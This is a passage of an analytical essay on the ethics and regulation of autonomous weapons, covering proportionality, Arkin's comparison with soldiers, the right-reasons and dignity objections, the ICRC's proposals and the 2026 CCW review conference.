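Most of the people selected as targets by a classifier that is right about 95% of each group would therefore be civilians. A car with the same error rate would sometimes brake unnecessarily for a bollard. Soldiers searching a village have the same problem as the weapon, but they can question people before deciding. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is too much, so somebody would have to choose a number for the weapon.

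### Weighing as well as sorting

Even a perfect classifier would not be enough. Under its rule of proportionality, the Protocol also prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" he anticipates. To apply this rule, someone has to compare deaths with military gains, and the two have no common unit.

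Suppose a drone finds a lorry full of artillery shells parked beside a house with four people inside. Destroying the shells may save a whole company if the enemy's guns are about to run out of ammunition and a battle starts tomorrow, but it achieves almost nothing if a ceasefire begins at midnight. The drone's cameras show the same lorry and house in both cases, because the difference lies in the commander's plans and the news from the peace talks.

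A commander could decide in advance how much civilian harm an attack's military advantage would justify, and a program like Arkin's ethical governor could count the expected casualties and apply that limit. But the commander's judgment may be out of date by the time of the strike. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. If negotiators announce a ceasefire while the drone is in the air, the strike could lose the military advantage that justified the harm, so someone must be able to recall it.

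According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long argued that they cannot, partly because nobody has a measure of disproportionate suffering to give them. People have no such measure either. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal in 2000 thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to value military advantage and civilian injury in the same way. It suggested asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided.

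That standard allows for considerable disagreement, and a machine's decisions might fall within that range. It also assumes that a commander can explain what he knew and why he thought four lives were not too many, so that others can tell him he was wrong. He can still do that if a program applies a limit he set, but if the program sets the limit, nobody has made the judgement that someone is legally expected to defend.

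### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would behave perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is more certain. It doesn't get angry, as a soldier might when a friend dies. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a frightened person can, and it could report crimes by soldiers fighting beside it.

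His evidence about soldiers came mainly from a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, carried out by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants, for instance by kicking someone or destroying property unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Respondents who were very angry were about twice as likely to say they had mistreated non-combatants.

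These figures are a good answer to anyone who compares robots with an ideal soldier. They are weaker evidence about whether robots would kill fewer civilians, because most of them concern attitudes, beatings and damaged property. Suppose, using invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 1,000 attacks, 2 out of rage or panic and 8 because they mistake them for fighters. A robot that never acted out of rage or panic but made 50% more mistakes would wrongly kill 12. Nobody has reliable real numbers, which is itself a problem for Arkin's claim.

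Waymo's record with pedestrians is based on hundreds of millions of miles of driving and on police reports about human drivers. There is no comparable data for war. Armies and their enemies often disagree about who the dead were, and outsiders may not reach the place for months, if ever. Clothes, weapons and weather also differ from war to war. Armies should hire actors to play farmers and surrendering soldiers in tests, but the tests would cover only behaviour that the testers had thought of.

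Enemies can also learn how a weapon identifies targets and change their behavior to deceive it. For example, fighters who notice that a weapon ignores people with shovels might disguise their rifles as shovels. If engineers then retrain the weapon to distrust shovels, the fighters can switch to another disguise, leaving farmers who dig ditches in danger. Pedestrians don't try to deceive self-driving cars in this way. A weapon's measured accuracy may therefore be out of date soon after the enemy encounters it, and keeping it accurate would require people who understand why the enemy's behavior changed.

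Arkin accepted part of this. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until researchers could show that such weapons met the standard. He opposed a permanent ban because it would also rule out weapons that might save civilians. His position seems consistent for someone who cares mainly about conduct, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapon.

### Killing for the right reasons

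The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser deny that better results would remove every objection. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they give two arguments. The first can be put in four steps:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war takes moral judgement.
2. Nobody can turn moral judgement into a list of rules.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
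4. So a machine cannot replicate the judgement that the decision takes.

To support the second step, they say that moral judgement requires at least one of several abilities that robots lack. These include adjusting principles and verdicts about particular cases until they fit together, seeing certain facts as moral considerations, using moral imagination, and having moral experiences that feel a certain way.

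The third step now looks weaker than the second. A language model can advise against giving a nut biscuit to an allergic patient, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. A trained network still runs on a fixed procedure, but that procedure may approximate good judgement even though nobody has codified good judgement. Purves and his colleagues can answer that an approximation will sometimes go wrong. But soldiers also go wrong, and if the machine did so less often, the first argument would give an army little reason to prefer soldiers.

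Their second argument is meant to hold even then. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. His country goes to war against them for a just cause, so he enlists, and he obeys every rule. Another recruit is a sociopath who feels nothing about killing and also obeys every rule. Purves and his colleagues expect us to think that something is wrong with sending either man to war, even though an ordinary soldier would have killed the same people. In their view, an autonomous weapon is like these recruits because it could not make its decisions for the right reasons, even though those decisions might match or improve on a good soldier's.

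Most of us would probably object to the first recruit, but it is hard not to suspect that he will murder somebody when his officers aren't watching, even though the story rules that out. The sociopath is a closer comparison to an autonomous weapon, and the objection to him seems weaker. Many conscripts have also killed mainly because they were afraid or because the men beside them were shooting, and their armies did not conclude that they were unfit to serve.

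Another question is whose reasons matter. A rifle has no reasons for killing, and nobody objects to that, because the person who fires it does. If an autonomous weapon is a tool in the same sense, the reasons that matter are those of the commander who launches it. He can have good reasons to destroy a particular ammunition depot, but he can hardly have good reasons to kill a particular man he has never seen, whom the weapon will pick out six hours later because the man matches a description. The commander only has a reason to kill people who match that description. The argument from right reasons is therefore most persuasive when the person who launches a weapon knows least about whom it will kill.

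Purves and his colleagues treat the lack of right reasons as one moral defect that other considerations may outweigh. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 10. If soldiers were sent, it would be strange to tell the families of the 10 additional victims that their relatives had died so that the killing could be done for better reasons.

### Why cars might be different

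The same argument seems to count against self-driving cars, which cannot act for moral reasons either. Purves and his colleagues reply that an army would deploy an autonomous weapon to make decisions about life and death, whereas such decisions are an unwelcome by-product of using a car to get to work.

In the interview *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro similarly distinguishes weapons from cars. He says that designers build cars with safety in mind, whereas the user of any weapon intends harm, which brings "a special legal and moral burden". He adds that the law treats victims differently. A carmaker may accept liability without fault, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to make safer cars. The US military can sue the supplier of a defective weapon, but a person it wrongly targets has no real legal recourse. Asaro also thinks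 commanders feel less responsible as weapons become less predictable.

The point about lawsuits matters a great deal for accountability, because insurance, recalls and claims for defective design help make self-driving cars tolerable but mostly don't apply in war. The intention to harm shows that someone must justify each use of a weapon. It doesn't show that a machine may never choose the target, since soldiers also intend harm and the law of war allows them to inflict it.

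A warship's automatic gun is a weapon built to destroy incoming missiles, yet few critics want to forbid it, and deciding to destroy a missile over open sea takes very little moral judgement. So the important difference may be whether a machine's ordinary work includes choosing which people to kill. The gun's work does not, and neither does a car's, since a car faces no such choice on nearly all its journeys.

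The philosopher Linda Eggert considers self-driving cars and autonomous weapons together. She uses the term "autonomised harming" for cases in which a person has left it to an algorithm to decide whether to harm someone, and whom. She worries that such systems lack what she calls moral receptiveness, meaning that they cannot perceive a moral consideration as moral, reason about how several such considerations bear on a new situation, or want to get the decision right. She argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents that can want to do the right thing.

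Her argument does not depend on the machine's job, since a car that had to choose between two victims would lack receptiveness as badly as any weapon. But she thinks receptiveness matters only for some decisions. It matters when a judge sentences a criminal but not when a machine sorts recycling, and she thinks it probably matters most when a decision sacrifices innocent people for something else. Such decisions are rare in traffic, and German law forbids a car to weigh the potential victims' personal characteristics. In war, every attack near civilians involves such a decision. This difference is a better reason than the machine's purpose alone for treating cars and weapons differently.

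Eggert also argues that autonomous cars and weapons need different principles. A car should reduce harm to everyone, while a weapon should attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack. A weapon should also follow stricter rules than soldiers do in practice. We may partly excuse a terrified soldier who shoots a civilian he took for a bomber. We can't excuse a robot that way, because it was never terrified. Its programmers don't have that excuse either, because they chose its behavior months earlier, in an office, with time to think. If Eggert is right, it isn't enough for an autonomous weapon to behave no worse than our soldiers, just as it isn't enough for an autonomous car to drive better than a drunk driver.

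Eggert does not think these concerns are always decisive. Machines might reduce harm while leaving fewer people who could be punished for the harm that remains. She says it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm merely because somebody could answer for it.

### The dignity objection

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable even if they obeyed the law of war. He and Asaro have both argued that a machine should not decide to kill a person. In their view, even an enemy soldier who can lawfully be killed is still a person, and whoever kills him should be able to recognise that and decide to spare him. A machine can do neither, so it treats him as an object when it kills him.

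Critics reply that ordinary weapons are no more respectful. A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference 20 kilometres away does not see the people it kills, and soldiers who beat a man to death out of hatred do not treat him with dignity just because they are human. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, has pointed out that "dignity" has several meanings and warned other opponents against relying on dignity alone. Civilians' dignity also counts, and if a machine would kill fewer of them, an absolute ban on killing by machine would spare soldiers an indignity but let more civilians die.

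Defenders can answer that somebody at least thought about the place the gunner was shelling, but somebody also thinks about where an autonomous weapon will search for targets. The two still differ because the autonomous weapon attacks individuals for fitting a profile, such as adults carrying long objects in a certain valley. Being killed for fitting a description does seem degrading. Landmines are worse in this respect, since they kill anyone heavy enough to set them off. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they maimed civilians.

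The objection is therefore hard to dismiss or to weigh. It probably strengthens the case against weapons that target people somewhat, but it isn't enough to make that case without evidence about who would die if those weapons weren't used.

### Three policies

Someone who thinks avoiding harm is enough should want armies to test autonomous weapons and deploy those that spare more protected people than soldiers would. If such weapons existed, they should probably want armies to be required to use them. They would also have to insist on testing against an enemy trying to deceive the weapon, on independent counts of the dead, and on withdrawing the weapon if its record gets worse. No army has published such results, so for now the view supports research much better than deployment.

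Someone who thinks responsibility requires a grasp of harm will want a person with that grasp to make the judgement. The person could approve each attack. This is less safe than it sounds, because a tired operator who approves 80 targets an hour isn't applying his understanding to any of them. Alternatively, the person could set the conditions of use, such as where the weapon operates, for how long and against what.

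A commander's control over where and when a weapon operates can replace control over each attack only if those conditions make the protected category easy to apply. A commander who releases a weapon for half an hour over a stretch of sea where the only vessels are enemy warships has in effect judged every attack it could make. If he releases it for a day over a town, he has judged almost none of them, because he does not know who will walk down which street, and this leaves the hard cases to the machine.

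The third policy, which the ICRC supports, is to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly envisage a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions civilians, as well as wounded, sick and surrendering fighters, and the prohibition on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so that nobody survives. An army whose weapons cannot recognise a surrender may fight this way without anyone having ordered it. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

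The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may attack to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become targets only through how people use them, so unlike a tank, they can stop being targets before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers.

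This policy replaces a category that machines apply badly with one they can apply fairly well, but the new category is still a proxy. A weapon that correctly recognises a tank may kill a crew who were about to climb out and surrender. The proxy works because civilians seldom ride in tanks and a crew that has given up can usually get away from the vehicle. The ICRC bases its case mainly on the risk of unlawful killing, so a machine that recognised surrender better than soldiers do would weaken that case. Someone who argues from dignity or from the need to act for the right reasons would still want the ban.

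### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members work by consensus, so one country can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on the elements of a possible agreement about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

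The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, shows where the experts had provisionally agreed. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it mostly describes as control over the conditions of use. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person's intervention, including by learning during use, and that people can switch it off in time. They should also test it in realistic simulations and try to reduce bias in its data.

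The draft states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A weapon's sensitivity to civilians would therefore not relieve anyone of responsibility for the people it killed. The draft would also require states to investigate possible violations of the law. But a rule that someone remains responsible does not identify that person or give victims a court that can hear their claims.

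A July version of the experts' report no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC asked for both rules. The experts made further changes before adopting the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

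The United Nations' automatic transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also shows how far apart governments remained. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, which is close to Arkin's view. It accepted that people should control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. Austria wanted a binding protocol and said humans must always stay in control. Britain stressed that work should continue within the CCW with military and technical expertise, and China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" should not mean constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use.

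The United States has had its own directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The Pentagon's January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive also calls for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. The directive combines the first policy with the looser form of the second and does not ban targeting people.

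The review conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026. A majority of countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) also lists Israel among the countries that resisted. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument. The experts have two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding.

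The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, as Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had voted for negotiations the month before. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The existing law of war applies to these weapons whatever the experts produce, but the experts could clarify what "human judgement and control" requires. An army can now claim to meet that standard whether its officers examine every target or approve a day in which the weapons find and attack targets over a town. The farmer with the rifle is much safer if officers examine every target.
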